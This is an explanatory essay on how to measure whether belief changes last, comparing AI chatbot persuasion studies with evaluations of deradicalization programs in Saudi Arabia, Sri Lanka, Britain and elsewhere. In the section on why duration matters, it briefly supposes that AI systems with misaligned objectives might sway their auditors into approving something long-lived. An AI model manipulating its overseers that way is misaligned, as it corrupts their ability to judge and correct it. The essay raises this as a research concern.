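# Measuring Whether AI Persuasion Changes Beliefs for Good: Lessons from Deradicalization Programs

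## What counts as a lasting change of belief?

A person who has been persuaded may drift back to the old view within days. A *durable belief change* is one that an intervention caused and that is still present at a stated later time, without anyone repeating the intervention. Programs for imprisoned extremists have tried to produce such changes for decades, and researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now look for them in people who have argued with a chatbot. Suppose a detainee in a prison program says that he has renounced violence. Suppose also that a participant in an online survey talks with a chatbot about a government policy, and afterward her agreement with the policy has risen from 30 to 45 on a 0–100 scale. What evidence would show that either change is durable?

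Both cases are close to real ones. *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) compares five national programs, including Saudi Arabia's, where counselors tell detainees that they can join the program and renounce their movement or face time in prison. Many give up their stated beliefs after a single session, but the counselors usually hold several more, which suggests that they don't assume a first recantation is sincere. The survey participant resembles those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), who rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. On average, the AI systems shifted participants' ratings more than champion debaters did.

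### Belief, attitude, intention and behavior

Psychologists distinguish four things that people conflate in ordinary speech. *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a *belief* as a subjective probability, or how likely a person thinks it is that one thing is associated with another, such as armed attacks with the fall of a government. An *attitude* is an evaluation, such as approval of the group carrying out the attacks. An *intention* is a willingness to do something, and *behavior* is what the person openly does.

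Attitudes and intentions are moderately related to behavior. Albarracín and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of many studies in which attitudes and behavior had an average correlation of .52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Attitudes therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in behavior. In research on condom use and exercise, the average correlations between intentions and behavior ranged from .44 to .56. People can also behave with less hostility than they report. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe a 1934 study in which American hotel and restaurant owners reported much more hostility to serving a young Chinese couple than they showed when the couple arrived.

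Agreement with a policy is an attitude, though it usually rests on beliefs about what the policy would do. AI researchers use the two terms loosely. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured moral judgments and calls the result "belief change". This does little harm as long as researchers report what they asked. Some psychologists hold that people don't store attitudes in memory but construct them whenever someone asks. Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that memory can store attitudes, but allow that people construct some of them on the spot. If the survey participant constructs hers, a second answer of 45 half a year later means that she has kept something that leads her to 45 again, perhaps a fact the chatbot gave her, rather than the 45 itself.

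Researchers on extremism similarly distinguish *deradicalization*, which means giving up the beliefs that justify extremist violence, from *disengagement*, which means no longer taking part in the violence, whether or not beliefs change. Feddes notes in *Socio-psychological factors involved in measures of disengagement and deradicalization* that people often disengage without giving up their radical ideology. Horgan and Braddock write that when the leaders of armed groups in Colombia decided to demobilize, the fighters had to return to society, and some still supported their group's aims. Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison point out in *Deradicalization in history and psychology* that injury or imprisonment can also force a person to stop taking part in violence.

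Definitions of deradicalization differ in how much a person must give up. Horgan and Braddock require a change in thinking that presumably lowers the risk of a return to terrorism. Suedfeld and colleagues compare this with a stricter definition from Rabasa and colleagues, which also requires the person to embrace mainstream values. A detainee who still wants a theocratic state, but now thinks it wrong to kill for one, would meet only the first definition.

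### Compliance, identification and internalization

Even if the detainee's words and conduct have both changed, the reason matters because it determines when the change will disappear. The psychologist Herbert Kelman gave an influential account of this in a 1961 article, reprinted in *Foundations of Communications Theory* (Sereno and Mortensen, 1970). Kelman had started by distinguishing public conformity from private acceptance, but accounts of "thought reform" in Chinese prisons did not fit that division. The prisoners seemed to believe the new doctrine, but the belief was isolated from their other values and depended heavily on outside support.

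Kelman therefore distinguished three processes. In *compliance*, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or avoid a punishment that someone else controls. A detainee says the right thing because the panel has a say in his release. He says it where the panel can find out, and stops when it no longer benefits him. (The field calls it false compliance when a prisoner deliberately pretends to have reformed.) In *identification*, the person does believe the new view, but he holds it because it belongs to a relationship he values, such as one with an admired cleric. The view matters most when he is acting within that relationship, and he loses it if the relationship sours. In *internalization*, a person accepts a view because its content fits his own values. He weighs it against other views whenever those values are at stake, whether or not anyone is watching, and drops it if he finds that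 another view serves those values better. Kelman added that real cases usually mix the three.

Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes the experiment that first tested the scheme. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power to reward and punish, as attractive, as credible, or, for comparison, as low in all three respects. Each student then answered three questionnaires about the same attitude: one whose answers the speaker could observe, one with the speaker on the student's mind but not observing, and one with the speaker neither observing nor on the student's mind. The powerful speaker influenced answers only under observation. The attractive speaker influenced them when on the student's mind, and the credible speaker influenced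 them in all three conditions.

A single questionnaire, answered under the speaker's surveillance, could have missed all of this. A questionnaire given much later could miss it too, because compliance can last for years if the surveillance continues, as it may for a released prisoner whom the police still watch. Suedfeld and colleagues observe that deradicalization programs generally hope for internalization but use methods that may foster the other two processes.

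### Persistence and resistance

*Persistence* is how much of a change remains as time passes. *Resistance* is how well a changed belief survives a direct argument against it. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term for several separable outcomes, such as these two, that have different causes.

An experiment that Lumsdaine and Janis published in 1953 (also covered in Sereno and Mortensen's collection) shows that two opinions can persist equally well but differ in how well they withstand a counterargument. People heard a talk arguing that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. Some heard only the supporting arguments, while others heard a version that included opposing ones. A week later, half of each group heard a counterargument before stating their opinions again. The two versions were equally persuasive among people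 who did not hear the counterargument. Among those who heard it, the people given only the supporting arguments gave up more of their new opinion.

A new belief can also withstand counterarguments at first and still fade with time. After a long conversation about a policy, a person may be able to answer every objection the next morning, but a year later have forgotten the answers and lost the conviction, even though nobody argued back. Outside a laboratory, the effects of time and counterarguments are hard to separate, because a former detainee goes home to old friends and a survey participant reads newspapers that disagree with the chatbot. Some of what looks like fading with time may be the effect of opposing arguments.

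### The effect at a later time

The participant who moved from 30 to 45 might have moved without the chatbot. To find out how much the conversation did, researchers compare a treatment group, which has it, with a control group, which does not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, measures the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' mean opinions after treatment. The same subtraction works at any later time *t*:

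$$\text{Effect}(t) = \text{treatment mean}(t) - \text{control mean}(t)$$

*Retention* is the share of the immediate effect that is still there:

$$\text{Retention}(t) = \frac{\text{Effect}(t)}{\text{Effect}(\text{immediately after})}$$

In this invented example, the control group's views also shift because favorable news about the policy reaches everyone in the months after the conversation.

| | Before | Immediately after | Six months later |
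| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment mean | 30 | 45 | 41 |
| Control mean | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Effect | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The difference between the treatment and control groups fell from 12 points to 3, so retention is 25%. Looking only at the treatment group would give 73%, because it kept 11 of the 15 points it had gained, but by then the control group had gained 8 points without any persuasion. Unfavorable news would make retention look too low instead. If the later means were 35 for the treatment group and 26 for the control group, the treatment group would have kept only a third of its gain, but the effect would be 9 points and retention 75%.

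Control groups do drift in practice. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, gave 400 people either a chatbot dialogue meant to make them readier to admit that they might be wrong, or an unrelated conversation of the same length. On a 7-point scale the treatment group rose by 0.26 and the control group by 0.073, so the effect was 0.187. Without the control group it would have looked about 40% larger. Two weeks later the effect was practically unchanged, and Mahjabin and Baten put retention at 1.02, or all of it. (They compared changes from the starting score, which gives the same answer as comparing means when the groups start level.)

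Their data also show how little can be learned from one person's score. They calculated that a person's score had to change by about 0.78 points before measurement error became an unlikely explanation. In the treatment group, 14.5% improved by that much, but so did 4.5% of the control group. A real change in one person therefore does not prove that the conversation caused it, and the opening question about the survey participant can be answered only for groups of people like her.

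Retention can mislead when reported without the size of the effect. A conversation that moves people by 2 points, all of which lasts, has about the same lasting effect as one that moves them by 13 points, of which 15% lasts. Retention is also no more certain than the two effects used to calculate it. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and they report retention of 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so even if the immediate effect were known exactly, retention could be anywhere from about 3% to about 26%.

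The subtraction is valid only if the groups are comparable. Random assignment lets chance decide who talks to the persuader, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. An *active control* is a comparison group that has a similar conversation with no persuasive aim. Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that chatting with a machine could not by itself explain the difference. *Attrition*, the loss of participants between the first measurement and a later one, distorts the result if those who leave differ from those who stay. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 6 of 53 participants did not return after two weeks. Dropping out had no significant link to gender, but the six may still have been the least persuaded.

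### Why duration matters for AI

A shift in belief that is gone in a week matters mostly for people who must decide something that week, such as voters just before an election. To influence later decisions, a persuader has to hold the conversation shortly before them or keep repeating it. If a shift lasts a year, timing matters much less, and the effects of separate conversations can add up. Hackenburg and colleagues accordingly suggest that the real-world consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people converse with AI.

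A shift in belief can still do harm after it fades. In one experiment, AI increased how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision, but the charity still had the money from the first one. The researchers also mention that AI systems with misaligned objectives might sway the people who audit them. An auditor who is only briefly misled could approve something that stays in use for years.

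### Where the comparison is weak

Deradicalization programs and AI experiments involve very different people and treatments. One part of the Saudi program, as Horgan and Braddock describe it, is a six-week course in which two clerics and a social scientist work with up to twenty detainees. Detainees then take an exam and have a psychological evaluation, and those who pass move to a residential center. Graduates get help with jobs and housing, the authorities continue to monitor them, and their families bear financial and social responsibility if they relapse. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were volunteers paid about £12 an hour. They could end the conversation after two exchanges, and the average conversation took nine minutes.

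We therefore can't use numbers from one field to predict results in the other. Retention of 14% after a short chat about public policy, for example, doesn't indicate how much remains of a commitment that someone once risked prison for. A detainee also has far more reason to pretend his beliefs have changed, since his release may depend on what he says. And it is hard to say when his intervention ends. If he is still peaceful after two years of monitoring and steady work, the clerics' arguments may have had little to do with it.

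In both fields, an evaluator has to infer beliefs from words and conduct, usually observed for a limited time. The two fields may also differ less in length of contact than the experiments suggest. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, many of them presumably for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the things that still need testing.

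## How have deradicalization programs tried to show that they work?

Officials who run deradicalization programs regularly report success, usually by counting detainees who recanted, prisoners who went home, or graduates whom the police have not arrested again. Horgan and Braddock, who spent a year studying five national programs, found that none had valid and reliable indicators of deradicalization, or even of disengagement. An indicator is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and *reliable* if two assessors would get the same result. Assessors can count recantations reliably, but the count is a valid indicator of deradicalization only if the recantations are sincere.

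### What programs do and what officials count

The five programs differ so much that Horgan and Braddock think "de-radicalization program" is a misleading name for them. They prefer "risk reduction initiative".

| Program | What it offered | What officials cited as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Ireland | Early release under the 1998 peace agreement, money, job training | Few released prisoners reoffended |
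| Colombia | Amnesty for some fighters, health care, job training, later also therapy | Less violence in the country |
| Indonesia | Talks with former militant commanders, help for families | Few detainees returned to terrorism |
| Yemen | Weeks of debate with religious scholars, then help finding work | Detainees renounced violence |
| Saudi Arabia | Religious and psychological counseling, family support, help with jobs | Detainees gave up their beliefs, and few relapsed |

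The Northern Irish scheme did not require anyone to change their mind, but that was the purpose of Yemen's program. Hamoud al-Hitar, the judge who led the debates there, claimed to have persuaded 98% of the detainees influenced by al-Qaeda, but it remained unclear whether he would count a graduate who went to fight in Iraq as a failure. Colombia's murder rate halved after 2002, but its program was only one part of a national security plan, and a murder rate doesn't measure what former fighters believe. In Indonesia, the terrorism scholar Zachary Abuza found no evidence that prisoners who were released early had gone through any deradicalization.

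European "exit" programs rely more on mentoring and practical help. *Evidence or Instinct?* (Maiberg, 2025) describes a Norwegian program for young skinheads in which staff counted the group's members before and after, and found that the number fell from 68 to 15 over three years. The drop shows that members disengaged from the group, but not that they gave up their extremist beliefs.

Maiberg also interviewed 12 practitioners in Europe and North America. Nine saw a need for tools to measure clients' progress, but only half used standard tools or set criteria. Practitioners also look for informal signs, such as a client having his tattoos removed or no longer wearing a neo-Nazi band's T-shirt, or a family reporting that their child has stopped locking himself in his room. Some practitioners distrust the available tools or prefer their professional intuition. They also hesitate to promise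 results, because they could lose funding or credibility if a client relapses.

Researchers have developed structured checklists for rating the risk that a person will commit extremist violence, but few have tested them. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025), a systematic review, found 20 eligible studies among 10,859 records. Even a good risk score would not show what a person believes, since someone can hold extreme views and be unlikely to act on them.

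### Scoring programs against their goals

As a remedy, Horgan and Braddock propose *multi-attribute utility technology* (MAUT), a method Ward Edwards and Robert Newman developed for evaluating programs with several goals. The evaluator first decides which programs to compare and why, then identifies the stakeholders, who are the people who care about the outcome and have enough power to influence decisions. They might be government officials, prominent citizens or even representatives of the extremist groups.

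Next, the evaluator asks the stakeholders what a program should achieve, merges goals that differ only in wording, and arranges the rest in a "value tree". In Horgan and Braddock's example, one branch is the rate of terrorism, which divides into domestic attacks and recidivism. The other is domestic esteem, which divides into national morale and political capital for the government. Each goal gets a weight for its importance, and the weights at each level add up to 1. Finally, the evaluator scores every program on every goal. In the method's usual form, a program's total is the weighted sum:

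$$\text{Total} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$ and $s_i$ is the program's score on it. In this invented example, the scores run from 0 to 100.

| Goal | Weight | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low recidivism | 0.5 | 90 | 70 |
| Few domestic attacks | 0.3 | 60 | 70 |
| National morale | 0.1 | 50 | 80 |
| Political capital | 0.1 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 1.0 | 73 | 72 |

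Program A scores slightly higher. If the stakeholders lower the weight of recidivism to 0.4 and raise the weights of morale and political capital to 0.15 each, program B scores higher, by 73 to 69. The method makes disagreements over the weights visible, which is useful when a justice ministry and a victims' group want different things from the same program.

But the scores used in MAUT, such as the 90 for low recidivism, have to come from data. Program A would get that 90 even if its graduates would have stayed out of trouble without the program. The method also cannot create a valid measure of belief where none exists. Horgan and Braddock argue that calculation makes MAUT more resistant to accusations of bias than interviews are, but the weights are still opinions, some of them from the officials who run the programs. Horgan and Braddock also let stakeholders give a goal a value of 0 if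 it is irrelevant to their program, and totals built on different weights are not really comparable. Koehler (2017) observes in *Preventing Violent Radicalisation* that evaluators had rarely tried to put MAUT or two similar proposals into practice.

### The missing comparison group

To credit a program with preventing violence, an evaluator has to know that the participant was at risk and would otherwise have turned to violence. Koehler calls both assumptions "essentially impossible to scientifically verify" and thinks it is equally difficult to show that a program stopped someone from returning to terrorism.

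He is surely right about any one person. A control group would get around this problem, as it does in the chatbot experiments, but deradicalization programs have almost never had a suitable one.

Without a comparison group, even a terrible failure is hard to interpret. Years before he murdered the British member of parliament Sir David Amess in 2021, Ali Harbi Ali entered Channel, Britain's early-intervention program for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. He met his mentor only once, although the police had commissioned further meetings. In *Lessons for Prevent*, a report to the British government, Anderson (2025) criticizes the errors but concludes that nobody can be sure a well-run program would have prevented the murder.

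The lack of a comparison group is most damaging when a program selects its participants. Suppose a country holds 1,000 extremist prisoners. Half are low-risk, and 2% of them will return to violence after release. The other half are high-risk, and 18% of them will return. A program that has no effect on anyone takes volunteers, and its staff remove those who seem insincere, so most of its graduates are low-risk.

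| | Low-risk | High-risk | Return to violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates | 400 | 50 | 17 of 450 (3.8%) |
| Everyone else | 100 | 450 | 83 of 550 (15.1%) |

The graduates return to violence at a quarter of the rate of the other prisoners, though the program only sorted them. Real programs sort people in similar ways. Saudi officials said their unsuccessful cases were detainees who had declined or failed the program, for instance because staff had screened them out as insincere. Yemeni officials said they released nobody who had directly taken part in an attack.

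An evaluator can remove part of the selection bias by counting everyone who entered a program, including those who dropped out or failed. Bias from how people are admitted is harder to correct, because those who weren't admitted differ from participants to begin with. In 2023–24, British police judged 87% of those referred to them unsuitable for Channel, so the people they rejected aren't a fair comparison group for those they judged suitable. Selection can also make a program look worse than it is, if the authorities send it their hardest cases.

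### Objections to random assignment

Random assignment would solve the selection problem. Koehler's main objection is that it would be "ethically impossible" to knowingly leave a control group at risk of turning to terrorism. If someone in that group then carried out an attack, other people could die. He adds that cases differ so much that a matching control group may be impossible to find, and that nobody can control everything else that happens to the participants over many years.

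Legal conditions can also make random assignment difficult. Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme (DDP) provides mentoring and theological, ideological and practical support to people who have been involved in terrorism. The Home Office's *Factsheet* (2025) explains that the programme is mandatory for some of them, and that people on probation who fail to engage can be recalled to prison. An evaluator could not randomly excuse half of those required to take part unless the authorities first changed their conditions.

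The safety objection depends on the assumption that the program helps. Koehler himself warns that a badly designed program can lead to more radicalization than no program at all. If nobody knows whether a program helps or harms, the control group may be safer. His point about matching is weaker still, since random assignment doesn't require matching individuals.

A trial also doesn't have to leave anyone without help. *Evaluating Terrorist and Extremist Reintegration Programming* (McBride, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes an unused design for the Saudi program in which only some participants would get religious re-education, but everyone could still receive the other services. Such a trial would show whether religious re-education adds anything, but not whether the whole program is better than none.

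Small samples are a harder problem to solve. If 4% of untreated prisoners returned to violence and a program halved that rate, an evaluator would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The DDP worked with 199 people in its busiest year. A trial that measured beliefs on a scale could use far fewer people, if the scale was valid.

### What the reviews found

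McBride and colleagues systematically reviewed how evaluators have assessed deradicalization programs. They screened 2,464 articles, found 271 on reintegrating terrorists or extremists, and kept the 37 that dealt directly with evaluation. Ten of those discussed how to evaluate programs, and the other 27 evaluated one.

Ten of the 27 articles were desk reviews of existing documents, and nine relied on interviews, sometimes only with staff. In the largest of the staff-only studies, researchers conducted 72 interviews with 29 people over 27 months. Interviewing staff is a good way to learn how a program runs, but staff have a stake in the program. Three more articles had current or former practitioners among their authors and reported overwhelmingly positive results, while the interview studies and desk reviews reported mixed ones. One such article, from Turkey, judged its program effective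 because more than 60% of the militants whom officers met decided to leave their group.

The last five articles, which covered four evaluations, used quantitative methods. In one evaluation, researchers coded case notes on 14 of the 18 people who had taken part in PRISM, a program in Australian prisons. The more often people engaged with the program, the more signs of disengagement they showed. But staff had written the notes, and people who are already changing may be more willing to keep coming. The other three evaluations, all of former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, had comparison groups. According to McBride and colleagues, only one of the three followed both groups over time.

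Reviewers who accept only experiments and strong quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment) as evidence of effectiveness have found even less. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed programs that tailor services to each client. It included 47 studies of how staff carry out this work, but none that met its standard for judging whether the work succeeds.

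A year later, *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) included 29 studies of work with young people, one of which met the standard. In that study, at-risk young people who received support at home as well as group sessions were less likely to join a violent extremist group than those who had only the group sessions. The odds were about 82% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10% to 96%, and the reviewers saw a serious risk of bias. They draw no conclusion about effectiveness and point out that a lack of studies doesn't mean the programs fail.

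*Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a map of the research, includes 68 impact evaluations, most of them quasi-experimental. These can't be read as 68 tests of whether extremists gave up their beliefs, because the map covers everything from policing to probation and its outcomes include citizens' opinions of the government.

Evaluations offer some hints about which parts of a program matter. According to *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, evaluators described education, job training and social activities as successful more often than religious instruction. If that finding held up, it would count against the idea that extremists change because they hear better arguments. But the reviewers warn that the underlying studies have substantial flaws, and employment is also easier to observe than a change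 in religious belief.

Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, draws on the same 12 interviews as her earlier article. She writes that there is still "no evidence-based data" to support the claim that current approaches work as intended. Valdebenito and Eisner (2025), in *Protocol*, plan a new meta-analysis, but pooling studies can't add comparison groups that the original evaluators left out.

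Koehler proposes inspecting the program instead of its graduates. His checklist has 64 items in six areas, including staff training, the classification of participants and transparency. An inspector can verify these items without a control group, and a program that fails most of them is unlikely to do much good. But a program could pass every item without changing anyone's mind.

### The British evaluations

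Britain has commissioned outside evaluations of both the DDP and Channel. The research institute RAND Europe delivered its evaluation of the DDP in 2023, after critics complained that the program lacked an evidence base. Anderson's report gives the main results for a sample of 38 cases between April 2018 and March 2020. Participants had made progress toward rejecting extremist beliefs in 39% of the cases, and showed positive changes in attitude or motivation, such as greater resilience or a wish to change, in 58%.

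RAND Europe was right to report beliefs separately, and the lower figure for beliefs is plausible because motivation may well change before beliefs do. But Anderson gives no results for similar offenders outside the program, so the 39% can't be attributed to the mentors. Some of those people might have changed anyway as they grew older or spent time in prison. The sample is also small compared with the 113 people the DDP worked with in 2018/19 and the 127 in 2019/20, and the result depends on how the evaluators chose their cases.

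The Channel evaluation is larger. The polling company Ipsos and University College London are conducting it, and they plan to find out for whom the program works, in what circumstances and at what cost. They will use case files and administrative data, a survey of practitioners, and interviews with participants, mentors and the panels that oversee cases. Anderson calls the design thorough, though he mentions no comparison group. In July 2025, he expected a preliminary report by the end of that year and a final one by the end of 2026. The work had already fallen behind, partly because of questions about consent and partly because the evaluators first had to validate their measuring instruments.

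## Can people be believed when they say they have changed?

A comparison group can show how much of a change a program caused, but not whether the change is sincere. Evaluators usually have to ask participants what they believe, and participants who want to go home have a good reason to say they have changed. A study of former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka is probably the best test of how far evaluators can trust such answers, because the researchers had both comparison groups and an extremism scale.

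### The Sri Lankan study

From 1983 to 2009, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, fought for an independent Tamil state. After defeating them, the Sri Lankan government held about 12,000 people as LTTE members and put them through rehabilitation. According to *Prison-based interventions targeting violent extremist detainees* (Basra, 2022), the full program included schooling, job training, therapy, family contact, spiritual activities, sport and trips to places the detainees had never seen. Officials excluded frontline leaders and others they judged high-risk from the full program.

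*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) compared 490 detainees in the full program with 111 in a minimal version that had only recreation, family contact and meditation. According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, five of the study's questions measured support for violent extremism, and eleven measured feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. The detainees answered at the beginning and again after a year. Extremism fell, and fell further among those in the full program.

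The questions about insignificance come from the researchers' theory that people take up violence partly because they want to matter, and will give it up more easily if they can matter in some other way. In a separate survey of detained Tigers, Kruglanski and colleagues found that those who had recently felt more anger, shame or insignificance were more likely to support violent struggle. If the theory is right, a course in motor mechanics could weaken a detainee's belief in violence by giving him another way to matter, even if nobody argued against that belief.

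The researchers then compared 179 released participants with 144 Tamils who had never belonged to the LTTE. The former LTTE members were less extreme, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, gender, income and marital status. They concluded that the reduction in extremism "was enduring". Basra calls the study the most authoritative of its kind.

This comparison doesn't justify the word "enduring." Calculating retention would require comparing the full and minimal groups again after release. Tamils who never joined the LTTE can't replace the minimal group, because nobody knows how former Tigers would have compared with them without rehabilitation. Kruglanski and colleagues were more cautious in an earlier report on a small part of the detainee population. Support for armed struggle had fallen over about nine months while a matched control group stayed the same, but they warned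 that the change "might not last" once people resettled among new influences.

### What else could explain the answers

The detainees were not randomly assigned to the two programs. Basra writes that the comparison arose inadvertently from how officials implemented the program. Kruglanski and colleagues matched the control group to the treated group on many characteristics, but the control group was at a single facility, which could differ in ways that matching doesn't capture. If its guards were harsher, for example, that might have kept the detainees there angry.

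The detainees also answered questions about violence against the state while in its custody. *Ilankai Tamil Sangam's Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, a critique on the website of a Tamil diaspora association, points out that staff of the centers were present during data collection. It also cites a United Nations investigation that named eight rehabilitation centers where detainees suffered torture or sexual violence. In Kelman's experiment, a speaker with power over the students influenced only the answers he could observe. The detainees had far more to fear than those students, so a fair test would have included a questionnaire that the staff could not see.

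Pretense alone doesn't easily explain the result of the one-year comparison, because detainees in the minimal program wanted to go home too. If both groups exaggerated their moderation equally, this would cancel out when the researchers subtracted one group's change from the other's. But the full program may also have taught people what to say. Its mentors, who included businesspeople, athletes and film stars, talked to participants about succeeding in life without terrorism. After a year of this, a detainee would know the approved answer to a question about armed struggle whether or not he agreed with it.

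Fear could explain the whole difference in the comparison after release. Many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced visits at home, according to Ilankai Tamil Sangam. Their neighbors who had never been Tigers presumably felt freer to complain about the government. The released participants may also have been moderate to begin with. Officials in the internment camps told people to give themselves up if they had spent "even a day" with the Tigers, who had forcibly conscripted some of these people. By the government's own count, only 1,351 of the detainees had been leaders or had taken an extensive part in operations.

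The critics also question the researchers' independence. One co-author, Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, had reportedly led the rehabilitation program, and another, Rohan Gunaratna, had reportedly advised on it. Yet Webber and colleagues describe those who carried out the research as unaffiliated with the government, and Basra credits "external researchers" with the assessment. These ties mean that people with a stake in the program helped to judge it, though they don't show that the data are wrong. They may also help explain why the team had wide access to centers that the Red Cross often could not visit.

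Some evidence supports the researchers' trust in what participants told them. Released participants who kept up their ties with other former fighters expressed more extremism than those who didn't. If everybody had recited the safe answer, the answers would not have varied with friendships, though people with such friends may also be less afraid of the authorities. A frightened person trying to please the army is also unlikely to have said what some of the women did. Daily FT's *Addressing psychological needs vital* reports that women from the Black Tigers, the LTTE's suicide unit, often told Kruglanski's team that they were proud of their courage and willingness to die, but ready to start a new life.

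Some former detainees also speak well of the program. In Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026), one of them, Thayaparan, recalls that senior officers "treated us with respect and dignity". The article says that those who entered the program had consented, but Ilankai Tamil Sangam cites a 2012 survey of twelve detainees, none of whom knew that they had any choice. Detainees could have been treated well in one of the two dozen centers across the island and tortured in another, and these few accounts can't represent 12,000 people.

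Everyone in the study had lived through the LTTE's defeat, so the defeat can't by itself explain why one group changed more than another. But it limits how far the result applies elsewhere. Released Tigers had no armed movement to rejoin and no recruiters arguing with them, so their new opinions, even if sincere, had met little resistance. Webber and colleagues acknowledge that such a program might work less well while the extremist organization is still active.

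The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the full program changed detainees' answers more than the minimal one did. It is much weaker evidence that their beliefs changed, and even weaker evidence that any change lasted.

### When release depends on the answer

A statement is informative to the extent that people who have changed make it more often than people who haven't. Rewards for making it reduce the difference. Suppose that 40% of the detainees in a program have really given up their support for violence. If nothing depends on what they say, perhaps 90% of those who have changed will say that they have, and so will 20% of those who haven't. The probability that a detainee who says he has changed really has is then:

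$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 75\%$$

Now suppose that only those who renounce violence can go home, so that 98% of the changed detainees and 90% of the unchanged ones renounce it:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.98}{0.4 \times 0.98 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 42\%$$

The evaluator would have guessed 40% before anyone spoke, so the renunciation has taught him almost nothing. If he counted renunciations as successes, he would report that the program had reformed 93% of its participants. (A refusal would still tell him something, because few people have a reason to feign extremism in front of a release panel.)

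These numbers are invented, but the incentives are common. Sri Lanka introduced a presidential pardon in 2009 for Tigers who completed rehabilitation. Yemen offered early release to detainees who took part in its religious debates and freed about 500 who admitted they had misunderstood Islam. Basra lists the offer of early release among the program's mistakes. In Indonesia, prisoners received cash after monthly sessions in which a psychology professor tried to gauge how radical they were. A volunteer in an AI experiment has nothing comparable at stake, though she may still want to please the researcher.

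Suspicion can make answers just as uninformative. Basra describes a study of French prison units where staff spent up to three months observing inmates for signs of radicalization. The staff worried that inmates were hiding their beliefs, and felt they had not done their job if they found nothing. Inmates adjusted their behavior in response, for example by shaking hands with female staff to avoid looking like fundamentalists. If assessors treat a refused handshake as a sign of extremism and an offered one as a sign of deceit, an inmate who really has moderate views has no way of showing it.

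### Usman Khan and Ali Harbi Ali

The case of Usman Khan showed British officials the danger of giving too much weight to a prisoner's cooperation. A court sentenced him in 2012 for planning to set up a militant training camp in Kashmir. According to the coroner's *Regulation 28 Report on Action to Prevent Future Deaths*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, intelligence reports consistently portrayed him in prison as a leading extremist who bullied and radicalized others. In April 2018 a prison psychologist assessed him with a structured tool called ERG22+ and concluded that his engagement with extremism remained strong and that there was a high risk he would return to extremist activity after release. His probation officer rated the risk of serious harm as very high. Shortly before he left prison that December, there was intelligence that he meant to carry out an attack.

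After his release, Khan seemed to behave well. He wore a GPS tag, lived in a probation hostel, met his mentors and stayed away from his old associates. The security service MI5 and the police investigated him and found no significant suspicious activity. Officials gradually relaxed his curfew. He also kept in touch with Learning Together, a University of Cambridge program in which he had studied in prison alongside university students, and his probation officer let him travel alone to its anniversary event in London. He stabbed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones to death there on November 29, 2019.

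Dearden (2021), in *More people may die in terrorist attacks unless prisoners are managed differently*, reports the coroner's concern about false compliance, or pretending to have reformed. The coroner feared that probation officers might "attach excessive weight" to things like politeness and obeying the conditions of release. The inquest jury found that officials had a blind spot about Khan because Learning Together had presented him as a success.

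Khan did not fool everyone, since the psychologist had judged him correctly 19 months before the attack. But officials gave his apparent cooperation more weight than the other evidence supported. He would have kept his curfew whether he had reformed or was waiting for an opportunity, so months of kept curfews could not outweigh what officials already knew. MI5 also did not pass the intelligence about an attack to Khan's probation officer, who should have had it. Khan was also less obedient than he looked, as a toxicology report showed that he had taken cocaine shortly before the attack.

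Nobody can be certain that he was pretending all along. In his last months he failed to find work, lost his mentors when officials abruptly ended the arrangement, and spent much of his time alone playing video games. He may have wavered and then returned to his old plans. An evaluator interviewing him in the spring of 2019 would have faced the same difficulty either way, because even a sincere intention to change may not last.

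Officials had much less evidence in Ali Harbi Ali's case. His school referred him to the authorities in 2014, and Anderson found that Ali concealed his real beliefs at his only meeting with his Channel mentor. More meetings might have exposed the deception, but Anderson sees no guarantee that they would have revealed how far his thinking had gone. Ali's views may also have hardened in the years before he murdered Sir David Amess.

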